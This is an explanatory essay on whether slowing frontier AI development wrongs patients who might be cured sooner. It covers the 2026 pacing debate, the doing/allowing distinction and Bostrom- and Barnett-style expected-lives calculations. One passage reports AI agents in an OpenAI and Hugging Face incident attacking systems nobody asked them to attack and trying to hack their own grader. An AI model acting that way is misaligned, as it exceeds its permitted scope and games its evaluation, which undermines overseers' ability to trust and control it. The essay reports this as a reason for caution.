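# Doing Harm, Allowing Harm and the Benefits Lost by Slowing AI

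## What slowing AI means and why it may cost lives

Slowing AI means deliberately reducing the pace at which companies develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People who favour it want time to make those systems safe. But slowing AI may also delay medical progress. About 170,000 people die worldwide each day, most of them from disease, and some of those who will die over the coming years might live if AI brought cures sooner. Does a government or company that slows AI wrong these people? And do their deaths count the same morally as deaths that AI itself might cause if its developers went too fast?

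AI is supposed to save lives through medical research. It helps scientists find a drug, the drug passes through trials and approval, doctors prescribe it, and patients who would have died live. If the first step comes a year later and nothing else changes, the drug also reaches patients a year later, and people whom it would have saved die during that year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later, and that he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he argues in the same essay for slowing down.

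A delay in AI need not delay cures by the same amount. Amodei notes in an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory pipeline, and he expects a surge of AI-designed drugs to overwhelm that pipeline unless governments reform it. Some patients will therefore be waiting for a trial or a regulator, and faster AI progress would not help them. So multiplying the daily death toll by the days of delay does not give the number of deaths a slowdown would cause, which has to be estimated.

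### Kinds of slowdown

A slowdown, broadly defined, is any deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A pause is a slowdown that temporarily stops some work. People who argue about "slowing AI" often have different measures in mind.

The simplest way to slow AI is for a company to hold back its own model. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic later delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it wanted time to improve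 the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its alignment (how far it behaves as its developers intend), and that no incident had prompted the decision. A company that slows its own work does not restrict anyone else, so medical researchers can turn to its rivals.

A law that forbids or delays development leaves developers less choice. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that the US government require outside testing of the largest models and have the power to block a release that presents unacceptable risks. He bases the proposal on aircraft regulation and limits the power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds a speed limit, under which a developer could not use a significantly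 more capable new model to improve later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. The restriction covers only that use, so by itself it would not stop a drug company from working with the same model.

The length of such a measure on the calendar can differ a good deal from the delay that it causes. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports what the group's model of AI development projects for three measures:

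| Measure | Projected delay (median) |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days, from January 2027, for every model improvement | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying as an experiment, if it kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
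| Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining | 2–3 days to the arrival of dangerous capabilities |

The last figure is so small because the company's research continues while the training run is delayed, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates it. All of these numbers are medians of very wide distributions. They also concern AI capabilities, and the effect on medicine would be less direct.

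An international moratorium would go much further, since states would agree to stop some kinds of AI development together. Lifland's group wants something close to this. It proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The group thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. If cures do depend on frontier AI, this kind of slowdown would delay them most, because it would last longest and no other country would continue the work.

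Governments could also limit frontier models while leaving medical AI alone or even supporting it. Amodei recommends roughly this combination in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants binding safety tests for AI itself, but in the sciences that AI accelerates, he worries more about regulators holding up progress. He suggests that drug agencies prepare now to let AI methods replace some existing steps, for example by accepting toxicity predictions instead of tests on several animal species. How many lives this combination would protect depends on whether cures come from specialised medical tools, which could carry on as before, or from general models more capable than today's, which the limits would delay.

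### The debate since September 2026

Calls for a pause go back at least to an open letter of 2023. Amodei thinks they made little sense then, because the models were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour that researchers needed to study, so nobody could have used the extra time well. Views inside the industry had shifted by July 2026, when 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. They wanted the option of slowing down but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

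Amodei asked for a slowdown on 12 September, for two reasons. The first is that AI, he writes, has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance. The incident hurt no one and did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

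His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult.
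- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and they can verify compliance.

Amodei hopes pacing will gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and thinks alignment research could greatly reduce the danger in that time. Pacing does not mean halting the training of models. He says that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

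Other developers responded within hours. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access, according to Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company supplies Anthropic with data center capacity, wrote "Dario is right", as Berkowitz reported. Three days later, the head of Nvidia argued against slowing development at a San Francisco conference where Amodei repeated his call. Nvidia sells the chips that most frontier models run on. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes his advice to "run as fast as you can" from the Guardian's report.

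Much of the criticism concerned Amodei's motives and his fitness to set the pace. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya read the essay as a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei is sincere and agrees that an unregulated race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. But he objects that all the proposals benefit Anthropic and that the industry would be regulating itself. Bank supervisors can do their job because the government requires banks to admit them. Without such a requirement, he expects the evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. These objections concern who should control a slowdown, and leave open whether a slowdown under better control would wrong the sick.

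The first results of the evaluators' access came in November and were awkward for Anthropic. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, had studied the company's internal data from mid-August to late October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation, and its best guess was that AI itself had sped up the work. The finding has serious caveats. It may not hold for "messy" tasks that are hard to grade, and METR's own staff disagreed about parts of it. Anthropic could also redact confidential material, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority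 of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. Most of the year under comparison also came before Amodei's essay, which itself described the acceleration, so the estimate is better evidence of the pace he wanted to slow than of whether he has slowed it.

Amodei's *Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes legislation on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, the speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He also rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed probability of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. This matters when comparing deaths, since a delay can save lives from AI only if it reduces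 the risk or if people gain from facing the risk later.

Several critics found this too timid. Lifland doubts that a slowdown within one country could make the risks very small, which he takes Amodei to imply. He argues that the American lead over China is much shorter than the time alignment research needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed legislation but thinks that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and that even the best safety practice it presents as a model for the industry is "woefully inadequate".

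### The terms of the moral question

The debate over slowing AI uses a distinction from moral philosophy between doing harm and allowing it. To do harm is to be part of the sequence of events that injures someone, as when one person pushes another under water. To allow harm is to fail to prevent an injury one could have prevented, as when a bystander with a lifebelt does not throw it. The doctrine of doing and allowing is the claim that, other things equal, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm. Philosophers disagree about whether the doctrine is true, and those who accept it disagree about which cases count as doing harm and which as allowing it.

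The act–omission distinction is simpler. It is the difference between acting and not acting, which often but not always matches the difference between doing and allowing harm. For example, a driver who sees a pedestrian in front of his moving car and doesn't brake has failed to act, yet most people would say he ran the pedestrian over.

Rights can be divided in a similar way. A negative right is a right not to be interfered with, such as a patient's right not to be operated on without her consent. A positive right is a right to be given help, such as the right to emergency treatment that many countries grant to people having heart attacks.

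A forgone benefit is a good that people would have received under a different policy. If a town council spends its money on a car park instead of a bus line, the people who would have taken the bus forgo it, although nobody has taken anything from them. Whether they have also lost something depends on the baseline, the situation used for comparison. Suppose an employer decides against a bonus that he had been planning to pay. His employee has lost the bonus compared with what she would otherwise have received, but she has lost nothing compared with last year's pay. A sick person whom faster AI would have cured is in a similar position. If AI is slowed, he loses nothing compared with his present prospects, but he may lose decades of life compared with the faster path.

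The remaining distinction concerns whose lives count. A person-affecting view compares outcomes only by their effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts the value of lives that may or may not come to exist. If a couple is deciding whether to have a child who would be happy, the child's future happiness gives them a reason to have it on the impersonal view but not on the person-affecting view. The two views differ sharply over existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Both count the deaths of everyone alive at the time, but only an impersonal view also counts the value of all the later lives that extinction would prevent.

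### Four positions

People who have taken up the question hold, broadly, one of four positions:

- Slowing AI kills the people whom faster AI would have saved, as the investor Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 manifesto.
- Lives that AI would save and lives that it would put at risk belong on one scale, and the right pace is the one with the best expected balance.
- Causing harm needs more justification than failing to prevent it, so deaths that AI causes weigh more heavily against its builders than deaths during a delay weigh against the people who slow it.
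- A delay, even one that costs many lives, matters little beside the loss of humanity's whole future.

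## The view that slowing AI kills people

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the Silicon Valley investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave this view its best-known form in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published in October 2023. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths "a form of murder" if they could have been averted by an AI that people prevented from existing.

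He doesn't argue for that claim directly, but other parts of the manifesto explain why he believes it. He thinks technology is the only source of growth that never runs out, and he agrees with the economist Paul Collier that "lack of growth is a kill-all". He regards AI as a universal problem solver and thinks medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together. He also expects AI to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the economic value it produces. If that holds for AI, the public would lose far more than investors would if it were stopped.

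Andreessen calls this outlook accelerationism, the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". In the AI debate, an accelerationist is someone who wants companies to develop AI as fast as possible, or at least faster than they do now.

A writer in Fortune (2023) responded to Andreessen by asking whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and what about the lives that AI might end. The first question was fair, since that year's open letter concerned the training of the most powerful general models. On the second, Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the names for what he considers a long campaign of demoralization against technology, according to 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”*. The reporter accused him of fighting a straw man and pointed out that venture capitalists gain when markets alone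 decide how people use technology. Andreessen's financial interest is a reason to check his claims, but it does not show that they are false.

### Replies to the calls for pacing

Since September 2026, opponents of a slowdown have had definite proposals to answer. One of them is Mika Newton, who runs a company that assembles patients' medical histories from the different places that treated them. Newton (2026), in *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives*, objects that the case for a pause rests on harms that might arrive someday and asks people to accept harms they can count today. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University estimated in 2023 that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 Americans a year. Newton calls this the baseline that a slowdown would protect, and gives two examples of AI improving on it:

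- An early warning system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals. Among the patients it flagged, mortality from sepsis was 18.7% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.
- A Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammography screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers without more false alarms, and cut the reading workload by 44%.

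Newton writes that "a thought experiment should not outrank a randomized trial," but only the mammography study was a randomized trial, and its figure counts cancers found, not deaths avoided. The sepsis figure compares prompt responses to an alert with slower ones, so some of the difference may be due to the patients or staff rather than the software. Both tools also already exist, and a limit on the next generation of frontier models would not remove them from hospitals.

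Newton partly concedes this. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorized more than 1,500 medical devices that use AI, and most of them do routine work such as spotting strokes on scans. If advocates of a slowdown want to slow only frontier models, Newton wants them to say so plainly and write an exemption for medicine themselves. Amodei's proposals do concern frontier models, so they wouldn't cover Newton's best examples. Newton also complains that both sides have ignored the patients. This is unfair to Amodei, who began his September essay with the diseases that AI might cure.

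President Trump objected to Amodei's call on other grounds. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. His objection is about how dangerous AI is, and someone could accept it without thinking that a delay would lead to any deaths.

A more sweeping argument appeared at the end of November on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of discussing AI risk. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would probably last much longer than anyone intended. On this account, AI progress depends on steadily improving computer chips and rapidly growing investment, and investment depends on momentum. A pause would frighten investors away and make money hard to raise again, leaving only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress. The writer concludes that "if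 no one builds it, everyone dies", reversing the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that warns against superintelligence. The writer accepts that AI carries an existential risk, perhaps a moderate one, but considers never developing superintelligence worse.

Katja Grace (2026), a researcher who studies AI risk, finds this fear hard to understand in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She thinks people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is as valuable as its supporters expect. She compares those who hold the fear to someone who is on fire and doesn't want anyone to put out the flames, in case he can never get warm again. She also considers the stakes of regulating AI too much "minuscule" compared with those of regulating it too little. Even if wolajacy is right about investors, the argument applies best to a complete halt. Under Amodei's version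 of pacing, companies would keep training and selling models, so investors would still have something to fund.

Accelerationists disagree about pacing. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, supports it under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Pacing could even bring cures sooner if careful development avoids accidents that would otherwise hold the technology back. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, moved in the other direction in 2026 and came out mostly in favour of speed. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, describes this as a bit of a shock.

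### Barnett's case for acceleration

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has made a more careful case that does not depend on calling anyone a murderer. He wants faster AI mainly because he thinks it would give the billions of people alive today better medicine, higher incomes and a wider choice of products.

Barnett argues that we can reliably predict only the near-term effects of a policy. Experts disagree about what a housing law will do over twenty years, even with plenty of data. Nobody would accept a devastating war because of calculations about its benefits over the next billion years. He thinks the same rule should apply to AI policy, and that governments should not impose large, definite losses on living people for the sake of a speculative distant future.

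The rule about near-term effects works against arguments that rely on the distant future, but many of the dangers people fear from AI are not distant. Amodei worries about what a swarm of agents could do within six to twelve months. The benefits are also forecasts. No AI has yet cured ageing or most cancers, and a prediction that one soon will is not obviously more reliable than a prediction that one will escape control. So we still have to estimate both the cures and the disasters.

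Barnett then argues that nearly every account of how AI could destroy humanity assumes the AI would be extraordinarily capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has described an AI that quickly develops molecular machines as sophisticated as living cells. Technology that powerful could also cure ageing or produce great material abundance. Barnett concludes that anyone who takes the danger seriously should take the benefits just as seriously.

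He is right that it would be inconsistent to imagine a godlike AI when discussing extinction and a slightly better chatbot when discussing medicine. But we can't infer what a system will do from what it can do. A chemist who can make a medicine can often make a poison, and we need to know her intentions to say which she is more likely to make. The link between the ability to cause harm and the ability to cure disease is also weaker for smaller disasters, since an AI could be good enough at hacking to disable much of the internet but no help with cancer.

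The same reasoning makes Barnett doubt Newton's suggestion that governments can exempt medicine and slow everything else. He expects general-purpose AI agents, able to do many kinds of human work, to improve health far more than specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Medical progress depends on the rest of the economy. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, he points out, because the scanners needed other industries, such as large plants for liquefying helium. If he is right, safety advocates want to slow the systems that would save the most lives, and an exemption for medical tools would protect the stroke detectors but not most future cures.

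Barnett also doubts that waiting would make AI much safer. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safe because people used them, found out what went wrong and fixed it. To him, current AI models seem to have improved in the same way. The comparison assumes that people survive the early failures and can learn from them, which those who fear an existential catastrophe doubt.

Finally, he denies that caution is a neutral default. To slow a whole society, a government usually has to force people to stop doing things they want to do, and that needs a justification. He knows of no case in which a general rule of caution before a great change has clearly proved right, and he sees no reason to think that humanity would have been better off if Britain had industrialised much more slowly. He presumes in favour of liberty because the freedom to innovate has lifted billions of people out of poverty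 and lengthened their lives.

This objection applies to laws and moratoria, but not to a company that voluntarily delays its own model. A presumption of liberty also normally covers what people do at their own risk, which may not be true of building frontier AI. In a discussion of AI risk on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter compared AI to a plane that might crash and that everyone has to board, whether they want to or not. If building AI endangers people who never agreed to it, appealing to liberty doesn't clearly support either side.

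Barnett would accept a slowdown that improved safety enough to justify the delay, but he thinks the chance that AI will kill everyone is very low and that a delay would hardly reduce it. He also denies that human extinction would end civilisation, since the AI systems might carry on without us. Some supporters of a pause have told him that it could be worthwhile even if billions of people died early because medical progress was slower. To Barnett, these supporters seem to undervalue the living, which is the accusation usually made against his side.

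### The argument that delay kills

Andreessen's claim is much stronger than Barnett's. Spelled out, it needs something like the following argument:

1. Some people will die during a slowdown whom faster AI would have saved.
2. The slowdown stops AI from saving them.
3. The people who impose the slowdown know this.
4. Anyone who knowingly stops a rescue kills the people whom it would have saved.
5. Therefore, the people who impose a slowdown kill those who die because of it.

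The first premise is a disputed forecast. Amodei told investors that AI could make cancer a relic of the past within a decade. Constantin (2026) reports in *Can AI cure cancer?* that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, and several doctors consider that timeline impossible. The premise can hold on a longer timeline too, because it only requires that a slowdown delay one treatment that would otherwise have reached patients in time to save them. A longer timeline would mostly change the number of deaths.

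The second premise fails if the slowdown doesn't delay the cure. A rival company may develop the same system a few days later, or the drug may already be waiting for a clinical trial. The premise could also fail, as Rao's motto implies, if fast development leads to an accident and governments then shut down the whole field.

The moral conclusion depends mostly on the fourth premise, which seems right in some cases and wrong in others. A gunman who keeps a surgeon away from a dying patient has plausibly killed the patient, and so has someone who deliberately sends an ambulance to the wrong address. But drug regulators also knowingly delay rescues by making patients wait for trial results. When a drug turns out to work, some of those patients have died waiting, yet most people would not say that the regulator killed them. In September an AI researcher named Jacob Coxon left the industry, accusing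 OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". His departure may have slowed AI very slightly, which would fall under the manifesto's phrase "any deceleration", but it would be absurd to call him a killer.

A defender of the argument could accept that drug regulators kill, or could narrow the premise. If the premise covers only people who stop a rescue by force, laws against AI development could count as killing, but a company's decision to hold back its own model could not. If it covers only rescues already under way, it would fit the ambulance case, but the AI that would cure these patients does not exist yet, so nobody has set out to rescue them in the same sense. With either restriction, the argument no longer shows that every slowdown kills.

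### Cost, responsibility and killing

People who say that slowing AI kills often treat three claims as one. The weakest is that **some people will die who would have lived if AI had developed faster**. This can be true even if nobody is at fault and the slowdown saves more lives than are lost. Closing a road after an earthquake, for example, can delay one ambulance but keep a hundred cars off a damaged bridge.

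The next claim is that **those who delay AI are responsible for the resulting deaths**. This requires that they could have chosen differently and could have foreseen the deaths, but not that they killed anyone. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown is responsible although he never touched her. Responsibility also does not always mean blame. A doctor with one intensive care bed and two patients who need it has to answer for her choice, and she may have a very good justification. If delaying AI would lead to deaths, supporters of a slowdown are in the same position. They owe the people who would die an explanation of what the delay is for and why a measure that led to fewer deaths would not be enough.

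The strongest claim is that **those who delay AI are killers**. For this to be true, everything the responsibility claim depends on must hold, and slowing AI must also count as doing harm rather than merely allowing it. Even a very large number of deaths would not by itself show that it does.

"Murder" adds further conditions, most obviously intent. A man who poisons his aunt for her money has failed if she survives. If everyone who was ill during a slowdown recovered, the people who imposed it would be delighted, because their plan never depended on anyone's death. But the law sometimes treats a killing as murder even when the death was not part of the plan. In England, a jury may find that a defendant intended a death if he foresaw it as virtually certain, and many American states treat extreme indifference to human life as murder. So an accelerationist could argue that foreseeing the deaths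 is enough.

The charge therefore depends on what a person knows. Oddly, it barely applies to a supporter of a slowdown who thinks AI will do little for medicine, because she doesn't foresee the deaths. It applies much better to someone like Amodei, who believes that AI could soon cure most major diseases and wants to slow it anyway. But he also believes that the delay will protect people from AI, so he is hardly indifferent to human life.

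The lack of identifiable victims matters less than one might think. Nobody can say today which patients would die because of a slowdown, and even afterwards it might be impossible to tell whom an earlier cure would have saved. But a terrorist who leaves a bomb in a station doesn't know whom it will kill either, and he is still a murderer. The difference between him and a government that slows AI is that he is trying to kill people.

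Andreessen may not mean "murder" literally. He writes "a form of murder", and elsewhere in the manifesto he says that his enemies "are not bad people—but rather bad ideas", which would be a strange description of murderers. People who share his view can drop the word without weakening their argument much. If a slowdown means that a million more people die, that is a powerful reason against it whether or not anyone committed a crime, and the people who chose it still have to justify it.

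### People who accept the cost and still want to slow down

Some people who favour a slowdown have described the harm it could do as vividly as any accelerationist. The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote her 2023 essay *The costs of caution* after a man on Twitter objected that people with a terminal illness do not have time to wait for a moratorium, an objection she thought deserved a full hearing. She wrote that five million families a year bury a child under five, and that sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent nearly all of the deaths that now happen every day.

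Piper expects AI to make an enormous difference to medical research. Instead of tens of thousands of leading biomedical researchers, the world might have hundreds of millions of artificial ones, all better than the best humans. Someone who thought we might cure cancer by 2200 should then expect a good chance of a cure within years of such systems arriving. She criticises fellow advocates of caution who ask why anyone would risk the world for trivial toys. Like Barnett, she thinks hopes and fears about AI rest on the same assumption about how powerful it could become.

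One essayist, whose grandparents were in their nineties, thought that hastening advanced AI might be their best chance of living more than a few years longer. She still wanted to slow AI down because the risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe seemed too high. A reader replied that he had thought about the question while his wife was dying, and that he also favoured caution, even if people like his wife would not benefit.

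Amodei started out as a biologist looking for better treatments for major diseases. He explains in his November essay that he moved to AI in 2014 because he had come to see it as the most effective way to speed up that work. Neither he nor Piper disputes that patients may die waiting for treatments. They disagree with Barnett about how likely a catastrophe is and how much a delay would help prevent one.

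## The view that lives saved and lives risked belong on one scale

Amodei, Piper and Barnett all weigh the patients who may die waiting for AI against the people whom AI may kill. The simplest way to do this is to count every death the same, however it comes about. A woman who dies of cancer because a drug came a year late loses about as many years of life as a woman of the same age who dies of a virus that an AI system designed. On this view, the best time to build powerful AI is the time that saves the most lives, or the most years of life, given how likely each outcome is.

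We account for likelihood by multiplying the number of possible deaths by their probability. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so a 1% chance that AI kills everyone counts as 82 million expected deaths. Public health authorities reason similarly when they recommend a vaccine that will kill a few people in order to prevent a disease from killing many more.

On this view, someone who wants to slow AI can't give the deaths it causes extra weight because a company brought them about, and Andreessen can't give deaths during a delay extra weight by calling them murder. The right path is the one on which fewer people can be expected to die.

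### Barnett's trade-offs

Barnett gives an example in which AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone and a ten-year pause would halve that risk. About 63 million people die each year, and the number should reach about 74 million by 2035. Using an average of 68 million, Barnett estimates that 680 million people would die during the pause, or 8.3% of the people now alive. The pause would lower everyone's chance of dying from AI by only one percentage point, which is equivalent to saving 82 million lives. It would therefore lose about eight times as many lives as it saved. Even a two-year pause that halved the risk would lose more lives than it saved, because about 1.7% of people would die during it.

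His critic accepted the calculation that, if future people count for nothing, a pause that lowers the risk by less than about one percentage point a year is not worthwhile. But he or she expected a real pause to lower the risk by notably more than that.

In a later essay, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) says he would delay AI by a year to reduce the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but would not delay it by ten years to reduce the probability by one point. Both choices are consistent with counting lives. The one-year delay would lose about 68 million lives and save 820 million, while the ten-year delay would lose 680 million and save 82 million. (Barnett puts the deaths in the second case at nearly a billion, which is more than his earlier figure for deaths from all causes.) He opposes a slowdown because he thinks the real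 choice is more like the second.

These sums assume that AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, including deaths from car crashes and wars. They also count deaths rather than years of life, which matters if medicine improves only modestly. Suppose AI gave each person just ten more years. The 680 million people who died during the pause would then lose 6.8 billion years. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, so with the extra ten, a catastrophe would take about 50 years from each victim, and each percentage point of risk would mean an expected loss of 4.1 billion years. A ten-year pause would then have to lower the risk by only 1.7 points to be worthwhile, instead of 8.3. Barnett's example still fails, but by much less. He gets the larger figure by assuming that AI would greatly extend human life, so that an 85-year-old who dies during the pause loses about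 as much as a child does.

### Bostrom's model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the same assumption and builds a mathematical model on it. He takes a person-affecting view, so he counts only the lives of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

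In Bostrom's simplest version, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes, rejuvenation medicine would keep everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

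Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then gives the average person an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years of life, and never launching gives 40. Launching gives more as long as x is below about 97%. This threshold is the break-even risk, where the expected gains and losses of launching are equal. Someone who launched at just under 97% would be swapping 40 years of ordinary life for about a 3% chance of 1,400 years.

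The general condition also allows for a better life after the launch:

x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁) / (q₁ · m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If quality of life doubled, the break-even risk would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%.

The very high figure comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, the break-even risk would be about 33%. If it added two years, the same formula would give just under 5%. Both are still high compared with the risk of air travel, but the much higher figure depends on a kind of medicine that nobody has yet developed.

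The 97% figure also shows what follows from putting every life on one scale. In a footnote, Bostrom allows x to stand for the expected share of humanity that the launch kills, rather than the chance that it kills everyone. Under the same formula, a launch certain to kill 96% of people would be acceptable if the other 4% lived for 1,400 years each, because total years of life would rise from an average of 40 per person to 56. Many people who might consider a gamble that everyone shares would still reject this as monstrous. A defender of the single scale could reply that nobody knows beforehand who will survive, so each person faces the same odds in both cases. The defender would then have to justify treating a risk shared by everyone the same as the certain killing of most people.

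### When waiting pays

Few supporters of a slowdown want to give up superintelligence forever, so the more useful question is how long to wait. Let p be the risk that a launch today would kill everyone, and L the number of years people can expect to live after a successful launch. Background mortality, m₀, is the share of people who die of other causes each year during the wait.

Launching today gives the average person (1 − p)L years. Now suppose that everyone waits a year, and that safety research lowers the risk by an amount d in that time. People gain the year of ordinary life they spend waiting. But a share m₀ of them die before the launch, and each of these loses the (1 − p)L years that he or she could have expected from it. The rest launch at a lower risk, which is worth about d × L years each. Leaving out some very small terms, waiting pays if

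1 + dL > m₀(1 − p)L

and dividing by L gives the waiting rule:

d > m₀(1 − p) − 1/L

Waiting another year to launch is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from launching by more than a threshold. That threshold is the annual background death rate multiplied by the chance that a launch would succeed, minus a small allowance for the year of life that people enjoy in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date uses the same condition.

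If the risk is 20%, Bostrom's figures give m₀(1 − p) as 0.025 × 0.8, or 2%, and 1/L as about 0.07%. Waiting is therefore better than launching immediately if safety research lowers the risk by more than about 1.9 percentage points a year, which is close to a tenth of the existing risk. If safety research removed a tenth of the remaining risk every year, the best policy in Bostrom's model would be to wait eight months and then launch. Waiting longer would be worse because each further year would remove fewer percentage points of risk, while just as many people would die.

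The rule also explains why Bostrom finds that both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. Very fast progress soon removes the danger, so there is no reason to wait longer. When progress is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. The longest waits come in between, when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily.

### Background mortality

These results depend heavily on the assumed annual death rate, m₀ = 1/40. At that rate, a world of 8.2 billion people would have about 200 million deaths a year. The actual number is about 62 million, based on Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day.

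The discrepancy arises because Bostrom uses the same death rate for every year of the wait. A constant rate of 2.5% gives people 40 more years on average, but it treats a 25-year-old as just as likely to die next year as an 85-year-old. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now, so far fewer would die in the first years of a delay than the constant rate implies. Bostrom's first appendix sets the rate to match 40 years of remaining life, and another lets it change when powerful AI becomes available, but none of the appendices compares it with the number of people who actually die.

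At the actual rate, about 0.76% a year, the example comes out very differently:

| Launch risk of 20% | Bostrom's rate (1/40) | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | About 200 million | About 62 million |
| Yearly fall in risk needed to justify waiting | 1.9 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Best wait if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year | 8 months | About 11 years |

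Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the people alive today would age during the wait and die at a rising rate. But the best wait would still be many years rather than a few months. Correcting for this doesn't change the 97%, because the choice between now and never depends only on the average number of years people have left. It doesn't affect Barnett's examples either, because he used actual deaths.

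An average also hides large differences between people. Barnett points out that a typical 25-year-old American man has about a 4% chance of dying before he is 45, or roughly 0.2% a year. If a launch carried a 20% risk, he would gain from waiting if that risk fell by 0.1 percentage points a year. For someone with a few months to live, hardly any rate of safety progress would be fast enough to make waiting worthwhile.

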